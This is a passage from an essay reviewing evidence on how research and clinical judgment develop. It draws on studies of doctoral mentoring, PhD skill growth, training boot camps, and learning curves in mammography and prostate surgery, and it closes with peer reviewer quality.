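|---|---|---|
| Published the dissertation in a top journal | 24% | +13 percentage points |
| Became a full professor | 19% | +10 percentage points |
| Received any citations in their lifetime | 30% | +16 percentage points |
| Average lifetime citations | 11 | +6.3 |

These are big effects, and the students hadn't chosen to lose their professors. The main problem with attributing the effects to faculty quality is that the dismissals did other damage too. A student whose supervisor is dismissed halfway through a thesis will suffer even if the replacement is excellent. Waldinger can partly separate this disruption from faculty quality, because some departments' measured quality rose when they lost professors who were below the department's average. He also accounted for the number of students per professor, and leaving out Jewish students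 did not change his results. His measure covers a whole department, so it can't isolate what a student learned from her own supervisor, although Times Higher Education reported that the students of highly cited supervisors were hit hardest.

### Two years instead of Vietnam

Waldinger's students spent about three years on their theses. A group of American doctors had a shorter apprenticeship, and many had never planned to do research. During the Vietnam War, the armed forces drafted about two-thirds of each year's medical graduates. A doctor could meet the obligation by spending two or three years as a research trainee at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's medical research centre near Washington. Trainees later called themselves the "Yellow Berets", a joke about draft dodgers and the army's Green Berets.

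*Long-term Effects from Early Exposure to Research* (Azoulay, Greenblatt and Heggeness, 2019, working paper; later published in *Research Policy*) traced the careers of 3,075 men whom the NIH had interviewed for the programme between 1965 and 1975. Of these, 1,929 attended and 1,146 did not. The attendees published an average of 78 papers after training and the others 37. Seven attendees won Nobel Prizes, and none of the others did.

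The attendees had stronger backgrounds than the non-attendees before they attended. To adjust for this, Azoulay and his co-authors estimated each man's probability *p* of attending from his medical school, earlier publications and other records. They then counted each non-attendee *p*/(1 − *p*) times to make the comparison group resemble the attendees. For example, a non-attendee with a 75% chance of attending counted three times, and one with a 25% chance counted as a third of a person. After this adjustment, the attendees still published about 60% more than the comparison group and were 15 to 21 percentage points more likely to start their careers in a research job.

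The adjustment can't remove differences that the interviewers saw and the records didn't show. Azoulay and colleagues hoped to solve this problem with the draft lottery, which assigned men random numbers by birthday, but a man's number didn't predict whether he attended. They rely instead on evidence that interviewers were poor at spotting talent. Harold Varmus, who later won a Nobel Prize, thought he got in mainly because he had studied literature and his interviewer's wife was a poet. The estimated effect was also at least as large among applicants who had published nothing, and the interviewers had less information about them.

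If the estimate is roughly right, two or three years can change a career, at least for doctors who join one of the world's best research centres. It is weaker evidence of how fast their judgment improved. When the researchers looked only at men who had started out in research jobs, the differences were much smaller, in some cases about half the size. So the programme seems to have raised output partly by turning doctors into researchers, rather than by making researchers better. Trainees who stayed for three years published about twice as much as non-attendees, while those who stayed for two years published about 48% more. The third year may have helped, but the NIH was also more likely to keep people who were doing well.

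### Errors, fashions and contacts

Even if all these results are correct, mentors may not be teaching judgment. They may instead be teaching students what is fashionable and introducing them to the right people.

Contacts matter. Eleven of the twelve transfers of knowledge about the TEA laser built on some earlier connection, and one came about because a scientist had been best man at a wedding. In a companion study, *Peer Effects in Science*, Waldinger found that the quality of the local department affected doctoral students but not professors, whose output depended on the quality of their co-authors. Students may benefit more because they have more to learn, or because they don't yet know anyone elsewhere. But the effects of contacts and learning are hard to separate, because the laser builders also relied on their contacts to find out what they were doing wrong.

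The evidence on fashion is mixed. The NIH trainees learned a distinctive style of research, moving back and forth between patients and the laboratory bench. Azoulay and colleagues think this counts against a pure status effect, since a famous name on a CV wouldn't change how someone works. But many of the trainees went on to run American academic medicine, where they could decide which kinds of work deserved grants and citations. Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi found that the most successful protégés worked on topics of their own and wrote few of their papers with their mentors, which one wouldn't expect if they had only inherited a fashionable subject.

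These researchers counted papers, prizes, jobs and citations rather than testing judgment directly. A well-connected person with average judgment can collect all of these. A better test would score former apprentices and a comparison group on how well they assess the same flawed manuscripts or forecast the same findings.

The laser builders also passed on errors. One version of the laser needed specially curved electrodes, and the laboratory that developed it gave others the equations for the curve and the impression that the machining had to be very precise. One British laboratory could not achieve that precision and lost perhaps six months and £2,000. Another British laboratory had filed its electrodes roughly to shape, and an American one had used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. Collins thought that a conversation between the two British laboratories would have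 prevented the loss. A student can similarly protect herself from her supervisor's mistakes by learning from more than one person. In a large laboratory the second teacher is often a postdoc, who may improve her measured skills more than the supervisor does.

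## What do doctoral students learn, and how fast?

American students take a median of a little under six years to finish a doctorate from the start of the programme, or about seven years from when they first enter graduate school, according to the National Science Foundation's Survey of Earned Doctorates. British research councils usually fund a doctorate for three to four years. Funding and custom explain much of the difference, so the length of a doctorate is poor evidence of how long people need to learn to do research.

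David Feldon, an education researcher at Utah State University, has studied what graduate students can do each year by collecting papers they wrote on their own and asking scientists to mark them.

### Twelve skills

For their largest study, Feldon, Litson and colleagues (2019), in *Postdocs' lab engagement predicts trajectories of PhD students' skill development*, recruited 336 students who began biology doctorates at 53 American universities in autumn 2014. Once a year for four years, they asked each student for a piece of research writing that nobody else had edited, such as a draft paper or a dissertation proposal. Two raters who didn't know whose work it was scored it on twelve skills:

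- Framing: setting the study in context, using the literature, and stating a testable hypothesis.
- Design: using controls and replication, and designing the experiment.
- Data: selecting, analysing and presenting them.
- Interpretation: basing conclusions on the results, considering other explanations, identifying limitations, and discussing what the findings imply.

*Null effects of boot camps and short-format training for PhD students* (Feldon, Jeong and colleagues, 2017), an earlier paper on the same students, describes the scale. A student's paper gets 0 for a skill it doesn't address, 1 for novice work, 2 for intermediate and 3 for proficient, and a rater can add or subtract a quarter of a point.

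The raters agreed well. The usual measure is the intraclass correlation, which is 1 if two raters always give the same score and about 0 if they agree no more than by chance. In the 2019 study it ranged from 0.82 to 0.97 across the twelve skills. In the earlier paper, agreement was highest on use of the literature (0.94) and lowest on whether the conclusions followed from the data (0.78), which probably takes more judgment to assess.

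### Only a third improved steadily

About 35% of the students improved steadily over the four years. Another 13% got worse and then recovered, 25% stayed at a low level, and 26% declined.

Feldon and his co-authors also sorted the students into low, medium and high groups each year. Between the first year and the fourth, the average score rose by 0.10 points in the low group, 0.28 in the medium group and 0.52 in the high group. Even the largest gain is only about half the distance from "novice" to "intermediate". The share of students who moved up a group or stayed in the top one fell from 37% between the first and second years to 24% between the second and third, and 7% between the third and fourth.

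The data from Feldon and colleagues are too limited to show that half of all doctoral students learn nothing. In the first year 31% of the scores were missing, and in the fourth as many as 57%, though a statistical test found no sign of a pattern in the gaps. What counted as high or medium also changed slightly each year, so a student could drop from high to medium without getting any worse. A student might also submit a draft paper one year and a proposal the next, with fewer results to interpret. Busy fourth-year students may not have submitted their best work.

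*Cumulative Advantage in the Skill Development of STEM Graduate Students* (Feldon, Maher and colleagues, 2016), a smaller study, also found this unevenness, which makes it easier to believe. It compared strong and weak starters among 75 students in science, technology and engineering. Each student wrote a research proposal in September and revised it in the spring. The students who started ahead gained more over the year, so the gap widened. In interviews, they were more likely to say that their supervisors expected them to work independently. This expectation may have helped them learn, or the supervisors may have trusted students who were already good.

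Supervisors may not always know what each student needs help with. In *Faculty mentors’, graduate students’, and performance-based assessments of students’ research skill development*, Feldon, Maher and colleagues (2014) asked students and their mentors about the students' strengths and weaknesses, and in most cases the student and mentor gave different answers. A student whose supervisor misjudges her weaknesses gets misleading feedback, even if they meet often.

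### Does one skill come before another?

Feldon's group thinks students learn research skills in a rough order. In the group's earlier work, graduate students learned to use the literature and frame testable hypotheses fairly early. Their experimental design and data analysis didn't improve much until they could do both. This order makes sense because a student can't choose a good control until she knows what she is testing and what others have already ruled out.

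The 2019 results are less clear, because the low, medium and high groups differed mainly in their overall level. A student who scored badly on design usually scored badly on the other skills too. These studies provide some evidence that framing improves first and analysis later, but they don't establish that any of the twelve skills stops growing at a particular point in the doctorate.

### Postdocs and supervisors

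In their second year, after joining permanent laboratories, the students filled in a survey about who took part in ten lab activities, such as discussing ideas, designing experiments and interpreting data. Feldon and colleagues then checked which answers predicted growth in the students' scores.

Students whose postdocs took part in laboratory discussions had 4.2 times the odds of improving steadily. Merely having postdocs in the laboratory made no detectable difference. Senior students seemed to help too. When they joined discussions, the odds that a junior student would move up a group between the third and fourth years, or stay in the top one, were 4.5 times as high. Nothing the survey recorded about supervisors predicted growth.

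The paper describes these students as more than four times as likely to improve, which overstates the result because 4.2 is a ratio of odds, not probabilities. If 20% of students improve steadily in laboratories where the postdocs keep quiet, their odds are 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. Multiplying by 4.2 gives odds of 1.05, which is a probability of 51%, about two and a half times the original 20%. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 1.59 to 11.10, so in this example the probability could be anywhere from 28% to 74%.

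Postdocs might matter this much partly because they are usually in the laboratory all day, unlike many supervisors. Feldon's team interviewed 82 of the students, and about half described postdocs as valued mentors or instructors, most often mentioning hands-on teaching and feedback. A postdoc who watches a student work can tell her within minutes that her control is useless, when she might otherwise take weeks to find out.

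But nobody assigned students to laboratories at random. Talkative postdocs may be a sign of a good laboratory, and supervisors may deserve some credit for hiring them. The null result for supervisors is also weak evidence that they don't matter. Students reported only whether the supervisor took part in laboratory activities, not how well, and if nearly all supervisors join in discussions, there are few others to compare them with. Students' ratings of their dealings with faculty, such as whether they could depend on them for good academic advice, didn't predict growth either. But these questions covered the faculty in general, so a student with an excellent supervisor in an unhelpful department might have given low ratings. Waldinger's finding that better faculty helped students' careers is compatible with these results, because he compared better and worse departments, while Feldon looked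 at differences in what supervisors did and in how students rated the faculty.

### Can a short course speed things up?

Many American universities put new doctoral students through a boot camp of two days to two weeks, or a summer "bridge" programme of four to eight weeks. Students tend to say these courses were valuable. Feldon and colleagues compared the rubric scores, publications, and survey answers of 48 students who had taken one with those of 246 who hadn't, during the first two years of their doctorates. The surveys covered topics such as confidence and sense of belonging.

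Across 115 comparisons, students who had taken a course showed no detectable benefit over those who hadn't. At the usual 5% threshold, about six of the comparisons would be expected to come out significant by chance. In the main analysis only two did, both in favour of students who hadn't taken a course, and neither remained significant after correction for the number of tests.

Feldon and his co-authors had expected this, because people generally learn more when they spread out their practice. They cite an experiment in which students who took a statistics course over six months understood the material better than students who covered it in eight weeks. Learners often feel they have learned more from the intensive version. Faculty also like short courses, partly because they take up less of their time.

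Karen Word and her colleagues replied to the study in *When Do Workshops Work?*, published by The Carpentries, a volunteer organisation that runs short courses on software and data skills for researchers. They accept that a longer course is better when people can take one, but often there are too few teachers or a researcher needs the skill within the month. Their main objection is that the study combined courses with different aims. If one course taught statistics and another helped students settle in, each could succeed at its own aim and the average could still show no benefit. New doctoral students also go on to take longer classes, which may teach everyone the same material and hide any early advantage.

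The size of the sample supports part of this objection. By the standard used earlier for a researcher's success rate (a 5% test with 80% power), the smallest difference that the study could reliably detect was about

(1.96 + 0.84) × √(1/48 + 1/246) ≈ 0.44

standard deviations. Only 22 of the participants said that their course had covered experimental design. With 22 in place of 48, the figure rises to 0.62. For comparison, Feldon's slides for the National Academies report that students who combined teaching with research were 0.40 standard deviations better at framing testable hypotheses and 0.48 better at experimental design. He calls these medium-sized effects, and the boot-camp study could easily have missed a benefit of that size.

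Still, on the skills that the courses most often targeted, most of the differences were about what chance would produce. A large benefit that lasts a year or two is therefore unlikely, but a small one is possible. In the Carpentries' own follow-up survey of 530 people, 77% said they felt more confident with the tools they had learned, and 54% said they had made their analyses more reproducible. Without a comparison group, nobody can tell how many would have done so anyway. The survey does suggest that short courses may get people to start using a tool, but that is a different sort of skill from knowing whether an experiment is worth running.

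### One year or two?

At California State University, Long Beach, undergraduates could join a two-year research programme or a one-year version for students who came to research late. Both offered paid work with a faculty mentor and similar classes and events. In *How Does the Duration of an Undergraduate Research Training Program Impact ...*, Vu, Arruda and colleagues (2026) compared 53 two-year students with 64 one-year students.

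| Outcome | One year | Two years | Clear difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published their research | 10% | 26% | Yes |
| Won at least one award | 47% | 53% | No |
| Enrolled in a doctorate | 36% | 26% | No |
| Average grade, out of 4 | 3.64 | 3.66 | No |

These figures come from CVs, surveys and official records. The outcome most relevant to research judgment was research skill, but students rated their own. Those in the longer programme rated theirs 0.28 points higher on a six-point scale, after adjusting for their initial ratings and backgrounds.

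The longer programme may well have taught its students more, but self-ratings are an unreliable measure of learning. Vu and colleagues describe another two-year programme in which students' ratings of their own data analysis rose after the first summer, fell by the end of the first year, and then rose again. The students may have rated themselves lower because they had found out how much they didn't know, since their skill presumably hadn't declined.

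The higher publication rate isn't good evidence of skill either, because students in the longer programme had an extra year to get something published. The students weren't randomly assigned, and the one-year programme chose people partly because they had already done some research. So the study doesn't show that one year is as good as two for a beginner. Vu and colleagues cite some evidence that more time helps. In that research, first-year graduate students who had spent more semesters on research as undergraduates wrote proposals that scored higher.

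### Practising the decision itself

Students in a traditional physics laboratory class use plenty of equipment but make very few decisions. They follow instructions, get roughly the textbook answer and blame any discrepancy on "human error". *Teaching critical thinking* (2015) describes how Natasha Holmes, Carl Wieman and Doug Bonn tried to change this in a first-year course at the University of British Columbia.

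They had students compare two measurements, or a measurement and a model, and then act on the result. To compare measurements *A* and *B* with uncertainties *u*<sub>A</sub> and *u*<sub>B</sub>, a student calculates

*t*′ = |*A* − *B*| / √(*u*<sub>A</sub>² + *u*<sub>B</sub>²).

If *t*′ is below about 1, she can't tell the two apart, so she should try to measure more precisely. If it is above about 3, they probably differ, so she should look for a mistake or question the model.

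For example, the textbook formula for a pendulum gives the same period however wide the swing, but this is an approximation. A pendulum with a period of 1.5 seconds takes about 9 milliseconds longer per swing when released from 20 degrees than from 10. If a student times one swing from each angle with an error of 0.1 seconds, she gets a *t*′ of about 0.06, and the formula looks right. If she times 50 swings from each angle and divides by 50, the error per swing falls to 0.002 seconds and *t*′ rises to about 3. She then has to decide whether she made a mistake or the formula is inexact.

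The teachers at first told students explicitly to compare and improve, then gradually withdrew these instructions. Once the instructions were gone, these students were 12 times as likely as those in a traditional version of the course to propose or make improvements to their methods, and four times as likely to use their data to identify and explain a limitation of a physical model. The differences persisted in a laboratory course the following year.

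This is some of the best evidence that teachers can build tactical judgment on purpose. The exercises come close to Ericsson's deliberate practice, since students repeat one decision and find out within the hour whether it helped. The comparison wasn't randomised, though, and students did best at the kind of task they had practised. The teachers had also chosen the questions and knew where the models would fail.

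### What carries over to everyday problems

People who learn to judge evidence in their own field don't necessarily judge it well in others. Darrin Lehman, Richard Lempert and Richard Nisbett tested this in *The Effects of Graduate Training on Reasoning* (1988) by giving reasoning problems to graduate students in psychology, medicine, law and chemistry at the University of Michigan. They compared first-year students with third-year students, and also tested some students at the start of their training and again two years later.

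Some problems were about chance and others about misleading comparisons. In a question typical of Nisbett's work, a baseball player leads the league after two weeks with a batting average that nobody has ever kept up for a whole season. A statistically minded person will suspect early luck, because a few games are a small sample, while others may think that he later got tired or complacent.

Psychology and medical students got much better at this kind of reasoning, but law students did not. All three groups improved at problems in "if-then" logic. Chemistry students did not improve at either.

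Lehman and his co-authors thought that chemistry gives students less practice with uncertain causes, because chemists can control so much in the laboratory. Psychologists and doctors deal with people, who vary, so they have to keep asking whether a difference is real. Two years of training can therefore noticeably change how someone reasons about evidence, but it depends on the kind of evidence they work with. The study didn't test whether the gains lasted after training ended. It also didn't assign students to subjects, but it tested the same people twice, which makes it less likely that psychology had simply attracted better reasoners.

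### Nobody scored the choice of problem

The twelve skills in Feldon's rubric fall mostly under planning and interpretation in Price and colleagues' list of 29 decisions. Raters scored whether a hypothesis was testable, not whether it was worth testing, so a well-controlled study of a question nobody cares about could earn top marks on most of the rubric. Feldon and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure bench skills. They also didn't measure how well students could judge when to abandon a project or evaluate someone else's paper.

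In these surveys, students rated their own ability to find research questions and reported who in the laboratory helped to find them. Neither answer shows whether the questions were good.

Doctoral students may not get much practice at choosing research problems. In science and engineering, the supervisor's existing research and grants usually shape what a student works on. A student could do excellent work for six years on a problem her supervisor picked before she arrived, and graduate with very little judgment of her own about which problems are worth working on.

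Researchers could start to fill this gap with the writing that Feldon's students have already submitted. A new panel could rate the importance of each student's questions without knowing what came of them, then compare the first-year and fourth-year ratings. The students started in 2014, so enough time has also passed to see which questions proved productive.

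## What does medical training show about the years needed?

Hospitals often record whether a doctor's decisions turned out to be right, while graduate schools seldom do this for their students. A biopsy shows whether a shadow on an X-ray was cancer, and blood tests over the following years show whether a surgeon removed all of a tumour. Medical training is also long. After medical school, new American doctors spend three to seven years in a residency, working in a hospital under supervision. Some then take a fellowship, usually a year or more of training in a narrower field. Researchers can use medicine's records to plot outcomes against experience, which gives a learning curve.

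### False alarms on mammograms

A radiologist who reads screening mammograms (breast X-rays of women with no symptoms) can raise a false alarm by recalling a healthy woman for more tests, or she can miss a cancer.

Diana Miglioretti and her colleagues (2009) studied 231 American radiologists who read about 1.6 million mammograms between 1996 and 2005. Those without a fellowship in breast imaging improved most in their first three years of practice, when their odds of recalling a healthy woman for more tests fell by 11% to 15% a year. A radiologist who started by recalling 12 of every 100 healthy women would recall about 10.6 the next year if her odds fell by 13%. In their first year, the radiologists without a fellowship recalled 33 women for every cancer they found. Those with three years' experience recalled 24 and those with 20 years' recalled 19, so nearly two-thirds of the improvement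 came in the first three years.

Radiologists who had done a breast imaging fellowship met the desired standards in their first year and showed no learning curve. The fellowship may have packed several years of learning into one. But fellowships were not assigned at random, and people who choose to specialise in breast imaging may already have been better at it. In another study, reported by HealthDay, fellowship-trained radiologists caught more cancers and were more accurate overall, but raised more false alarms.

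A radiologist can raise fewer false alarms without improving her judgment, by becoming less cautious, but she will then miss more cancers. *Accuracy of screening mammography interpretation by characteristics of radiologists* (2004) found no evidence that experience improved performance, and suggested that experience might only change how suspicious a mammogram has to look before a radiologist acts on it. Contemporary OB/GYN's *More screening lowers false positive mammography rate* similarly reports that radiologists who read more mammograms a year raised fewer false alarms but also found fewer cancers.

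Miglioretti's group saw no fall in the share of cancers caught, which suggests that their radiologists did learn something. There is also some evidence from *Association between Radiologists' Experience and Accuracy in Interpreting Screening Mammograms*, in which 28 radiologists read the same 200 mammograms. The 21 who routinely read mammograms caught 85% of the cancers and correctly cleared 66% of the healthy women. The other seven caught 84% but cleared only 56%. A difference in caution alone would not produce that result, though seven people is a small group.

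The amount of practice in a year can also vary widely. AuntMinnie's *Reading volume affects mammography performance* gives the minimum as 490 mammograms a year in the United States and 5,000 in the United Kingdom. At the minimum rate, a British radiologist would read three years' worth of the American minimum in under four months.

These numbers may also explain why radiologists learn to avoid false alarms more easily than missed cancers. About five in every 1,000 screening mammograms are from women with cancer. At typical error rates, an American radiologist who reads 490 a year will raise more than 40 false alarms, and she can learn about each within weeks. She will miss a cancer only about once every two or three years, and may not hear about it if the woman goes to a different clinic.

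### Two hundred and fifty prostate operations

The best-known learning curve in surgery is for radical prostatectomy, the removal of a cancerous prostate. In 2007 Andrew Vickers, a statistician at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center, and his colleagues published results for 7,765 men who had the open version of the operation. They adjusted for differences in the patients' cancers. Memorial Sloan Kettering's *Outcome of Prostate Cancer Surgery Depends on the Experience of the Surgeon* reports that the chance of the cancer returning within five years was 17.9% if the surgeon had done 10 of these operations before and 10.7% if the surgeon had done 250, which means one extra recurrence for every 14 patients treated by the less experienced surgeon.

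The curve flattened at about 250 to 350 operations, but surgeons probably kept improving after that. Among patients whose cancer had not spread beyond the prostate, Vickers's group found almost no recurrences for surgeons who had done 1,500 operations or more. Many of the remaining recurrences among all patients came from cancers that had already spread, so better surgery could not have prevented them.

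A surgeon who does 100 operations a year will reach 250 in two and a half years, but one who does ten a year will need 25 years, which is most of a career. Vickers has warned patients that most surgeons have very little experience treating prostate cancer, according to Memorial Sloan Kettering's *Prostate Cancer Surgery Often Performed by Surgeons with Little Experience*.

Keyhole (laparoscopic) removal of the prostate takes longer to learn than open surgery. Vickers, Savage and colleagues analysed 4,702 patients of 29 surgeons in *The surgical learning curve for laparoscopic compared to open radical prostatectomy* (2009). The risk of the cancer recurring hardly changed between a surgeon's 10th and 250th keyhole operation, but it was much lower by the 750th.

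| Task | Early result | Later result | Where the curve flattens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammograms, no fellowship | 33 women recalled per cancer found in the first year | 24 at three years, 19 at 20 years | Mostly after three years, with slow gains later |
| Mammograms, after a fellowship | Met the standards in the first year | No further change | No visible curve |
| Open prostate surgery | 17.9% recurrence with 10 earlier operations | 10.7% with 250 | About 250–350 operations |
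| Keyhole prostate surgery | 17% recurrence with 10 earlier operations | 16% with 250, 9% with 750 | No clear plateau by 750 |

Surgeons who had done open surgery first got worse results when they moved to keyhole surgery. Once surgeons had done 100 keyhole operations, their patients' risk of recurrence was 20.1% if the surgeon had done open surgery first and 7.8% if the surgeon had started with keyhole surgery. Vickers and his co-authors suggest that experienced open surgeons may have misread the camera image because they expected the anatomy to look as it does in open surgery. Only five of the 29 surgeons had done 250 or more keyhole operations, and four of those five had done open surgery first, so the estimates for the most experienced keyhole surgeons are based on very few people.

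### Decades in practice

More years in practice do not seem to help most doctors. Choudhry, Fletcher and Soumerai (2005), in *Systematic Review*, collected 62 sets of results that compared doctors' knowledge or quality of care with their age or years in practice. In 32 of the 62, the more experienced doctors did worse on every measure, and in another 13 they did worse on some measures. In only two sets, they did clearly better on at least one measure. In two more, doctors improved at first and then declined, and the remaining 13 showed no relationship.

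In all 12 studies of medical knowledge, younger or more recently trained doctors knew more. In one of them, doctors under 40 were more likely to know which treatments save lives after a heart attack, and less likely to believe in treatments that trials had discredited.

Some of this may reflect when doctors trained rather than how they changed. Most comparisons were between older and younger doctors, and many measured whether they followed current guidelines, which should favour recent graduates. Only seven studies looked at what happened to patients. The strongest of these covered 39,007 heart attack patients and found that mortality rose by 0.5% for each year since the doctor had graduated. The standard error was 0.27%, so the true effect could be about zero. Choudhry and his co-authors could not measure judgment, and accepted that it might improve with age (American Medical News, 2005).

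The learning curves and the review also cover different parts of a career. The steepest improvement comes in the first few hundred or few thousand cases, and most of the doctors in the review were well past that. Research on hospitalists, who treat only patients in hospital, fits this explanation. *Perceptions of Clinical Experience and Scientific Evidence in Medical Decision Making* cites evidence that patients of first-year hospitalists die more often than patients of hospitalists with more than two years' experience.

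Doctors' results seem to get worse later in their careers. Yusuke Tsugawa and his colleagues studied 736,537 hospital admissions of older Americans, according to Guts and Growth's *Physician Age and Patient Outcomes*. MDLinx's *Are older doctors wiser?* gives death rates of 10.8% for patients of doctors under 40 and 12.1% for patients of doctors aged 60 or over. It adds that seeing many patients may offset the difference.

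Surgeons may maintain their performance with age better than other doctors. In *Physician Age and Patient Outcomes* (2026), Heybati, Jacox and colleagues reviewed 17 studies covering about 7.3 million patients. Older surgeons' patients were generally less likely to die, while the three studies of non-surgical care provided some evidence that younger doctors' patients did better. However, Heybati and colleagues rated all 17 studies as having at least a moderate risk of bias.

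### Experience and clinical judgment

These studies measured knowledge, care and survival, but Paul Spengler and his colleagues (2009) looked at judgment itself. They pooled studies of how accurately 4,607 mental health clinicians made decisions such as diagnosing a patient or predicting whether someone would become violent. Clinicians with more experience or training were more accurate by 0.12 standard deviations. At that difference, a randomly chosen clinician with more experience would be more accurate than one with less about 53% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A later analysis of newer studies found an effect of 0.16, or about 54%.

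Radiologists and surgeons improve a good deal with practice, while psychologists barely improve. The most likely reason is feedback. A surgeon can see at once if a patient bleeds, and a radiologist can find out the result of a biopsy. In AuntMinnie's *Defining mammography skill depends on how it's measured*, Miglioretti recommends reviewing cases with colleagues to get more feedback. A psychologist who predicts that a patient will become violent may never learn whether he did. If the hospital keeps the patient in because of her prediction, she can't find out whether he would have become violent outside. By Hogarth's definition, radiology is a fairly kind environment, while predicting violence is a wicked one.

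Poor feedback may also explain why doctors' knowledge goes out of date. Suppose a new drug cuts deaths after a heart attack from 10% to 8%. By the standard used earlier (a 5% test with 80% power), a doctor would need about 3,200 patients who took the drug and 3,200 who didn't to detect the benefit reliably. No doctor can learn that from her own patients, so she has to read the trials. If she relies on experience instead, she can keep prescribing the wrong drug for decades without noticing.

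These jobs differ in more than feedback. Violence may be hard to predict even for a psychologist who hears a lot about past patients, because the cues are weak. Seeing more cases doesn't always help either. *Clinician Volume and Outcomes Among Patients Admitted to Nursing Homes* (2025) found that patients did about as well with clinicians who saw few nursing home patients as with those who saw many.

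People can learn the wrong lesson even from fast feedback. In *Improving radiologist's ability in identifying particular abnormal lesions on mammograms*, radiologists practised on one set of mammograms with immediate feedback, then read a second set. They caught 11.4% more of the cancers, but their ability to clear healthy women fell by 18.5%. The second set may have been harder. Or practice sets may contain far more cancers than ordinary screening does, so that the radiologists learned to expect them. If so, a student who practises on papers full of planted errors might start to see errors that aren't there.

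The outcome that matters most in cancer surgery, whether the cancer comes back, takes years to appear. Within days, a pathologist can tell a surgeon whether there are cancer cells at the edge of the tissue he removed, which may mean that he left some behind. In open prostate surgery, the chance of finding cancer cells there falls from 40% for a surgeon with 10 earlier operations to 25% for one with 250. But when Vickers's group compared pairs of surgeons, the one whose patients had cancer cells at the edge less often also had fewer recurrences only 58% of the time. A surgeon who judged himself only by the pathologist's reports could easily be wrong about how well he was doing.

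### Can medical training be shorter?

Two Canadian universities, McMaster and Calgary, award medical degrees in three years instead of the usual four, mainly by teaching through the summer. Their graduates must still complete a full residency, which takes two years for a family doctor and five for most specialists. If these graduates do as well as those from four-year programs, that would show that medical school can be a year shorter, but not that doctors need less supervised practice in residency.

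A more radical approach lets trainees finish when they can do the job. *The Otolaryngology boot camp* (Bondzi-Simpson, Lindo and colleagues, 2022) reports that the bodies that oversee residencies in Canada and the United States have both adopted competence-based training. Trainees advance by mastering defined tasks that a supervisor can then trust them to do. In principle, a fast learner with plenty of patients could finish early, though most programmes still expect a set number of years.

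How much time competence-based training saves depends on how well supervisors can recognise competence. They can watch a trainee put in a breathing tube and know within minutes whether she did it properly. For prostate surgery, they would have to wait five years for recurrence figures, so they have to rely on how her technique looks. Supervisors in a competence-based doctorate would have the same difficulty judging a student's choice of projects.

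People can learn some narrow tasks quickly. *Radiographers supporting radiologists in the interpretation of screening mammography* tested 15 Mexican radiographers, who normally take X-rays rather than interpret them, after six months of training. On a difficult set of 110 cases, they caught about as many cancers as American radiologists had, but they raised more false alarms, at a median rate of 49.5%.

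Relevant experience seems to help. In *Evaluating the effectiveness of abbreviated breast MRI (abMRI) interpretation training*, people who already read mammograms spent one day learning to read a shortened breast MRI scan. They then caught 86% of cancers and correctly cleared 86% of healthy cases, which met the American standard for full MRI scans. Experienced MRI readers still did significantly better.

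### What boot camps improve

Many hospitals run boot camps for doctors who are about to start a new role. *Effects of Postgraduate Medical Education “Boot Camps” on Clinical Skills* (Blackmore, Austin and colleagues, 2014) combined 15 studies of courses lasting 4 to 160 hours. Almost all were for trainee surgeons, who practised on simulators and usually got feedback.

| What improved | Studies | Average gain, in standard deviations |
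|---|---|---|
| Clinical skills | 6 | 1.78 |
| Knowledge | 4 | 2.08 |
| Confidence | 8 | 1.89 |

After a boot camp, the average medical trainee was more skilled than about 96% of trainees had been before it. By contrast, Feldon and colleagues found no detectable benefit from boot camps for doctoral students.

The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the medical courses mostly tested what they had just taught. A trainee might practise stitching in the morning and take a stitching test that afternoon. Feldon instead looked for improvements in broad research skills over two years. Most of the medical studies also compared trainees only with themselves before the course, and the review found no long-term follow-up. Still, a short course can clearly teach a procedure, since the gain was even larger, at 2.73, in the four studies that compared trainees' skills with those of similar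 people who hadn't taken the course.

None of the three measures assessed judgment. Most of the skills tests covered procedures such as tying knots and inserting chest tubes. Confidence is a poor substitute for a measure of judgment. *A Meta-Analysis of Confidence and Judgment Accuracy in Clinical Decision Making* found only a small relationship between clinicians' confidence and their accuracy. Bondzi-Simpson and colleagues describe a Californian boot camp for ear, nose and throat surgeons that aimed to improve judgment, among other things, but measured the trainees' confidence.

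The closest thing to a test of judgment in their review came from a one-day British course, where assessors watched trainees handle simulated emergencies. The trainees improved at diagnosis and at deciding how to manage the patient. But experts already know how to handle these emergencies, so the trainees had to recognise a familiar problem and respond correctly, which is easier to teach in a day than what to do when nobody knows the answer.

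### From patients to research projects

Medical training gives good reason to measure a researcher's experience by how many cases she has worked on and how often she learns the outcome, rather than by years. The mammography fellowship suggests that concentrated, supervised practice can speed up learning, and working through old datasets might do the same for a new student.

Like the pathologist's report, reviewers' praise and benchmark scores arrive long before anyone knows whether a result will last, and researchers will learn from them. How much their judgment improves depends on how closely these early signs match later outcomes, and the surgeons' 58% is a reason to check that match.

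The comparison is much weaker for strategic judgment. One prostate operation is a lot like the next, so a surgeon can apply what he learned from the first 249 patients to the 250th. Research projects vary far more, and the field may have changed by the time a researcher starts her next one. The open surgeons' poor results with keyhole surgery suggest that old habits can do harm when a task looks familiar but has changed.

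Unlike many research directions, a mammogram also has a right answer, even if it takes a year or two to find out.

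## Do experienced scientists judge results and papers better than newcomers?

Scientists use evaluative judgment to review papers, score grant applications and decide which published results to believe. Unlike a radiologist, a scientist who reviews a paper for a journal usually never learns whether she was right. Most people assume that senior scientists have more of this judgment than students do. If they don't, overseers may need fewer years of research than people who argue for starting early assume.

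### Who writes good reviews?

Editors at the *Annals of Emergency Medicine* score every review they receive from 1 to 5, where 3 is satisfactory. To find out what kind of person writes good reviews, Callaham and Tercier (2007), in *The Relationship of Previous Training and Experience of Journal Peer Reviewers*, asked 306 of the journal's regular reviewers about their careers and compared the answers with the scores of 2,856 reviews that the reviewers wrote over four years.

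After adjustment for reviewers' other answers, most credentials didn't predict better reviews, including academic rank, leading a grant-funded project and formal training in critical appraisal. Reviewers at university-run hospitals had 1.85 times the odds of writing an acceptable review. Experience on a grant panel also helped predict acceptable reviews, and membership of an editorial board helped predict excellent ones. Before adjustment, reviewers who had finished their training within the past ten years did somewhat better than their seniors.

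Knowing all of this about a reviewer would barely help an editor predict the quality of their reviews. Callaham and Tercier's model had an area under the curve of 0.52, which is the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen acceptable review above a randomly chosen unacceptable one. Random guessing would score 0.50. The model did about as poorly at telling excellent reviews from satisfactory ones, scoring 0.53.

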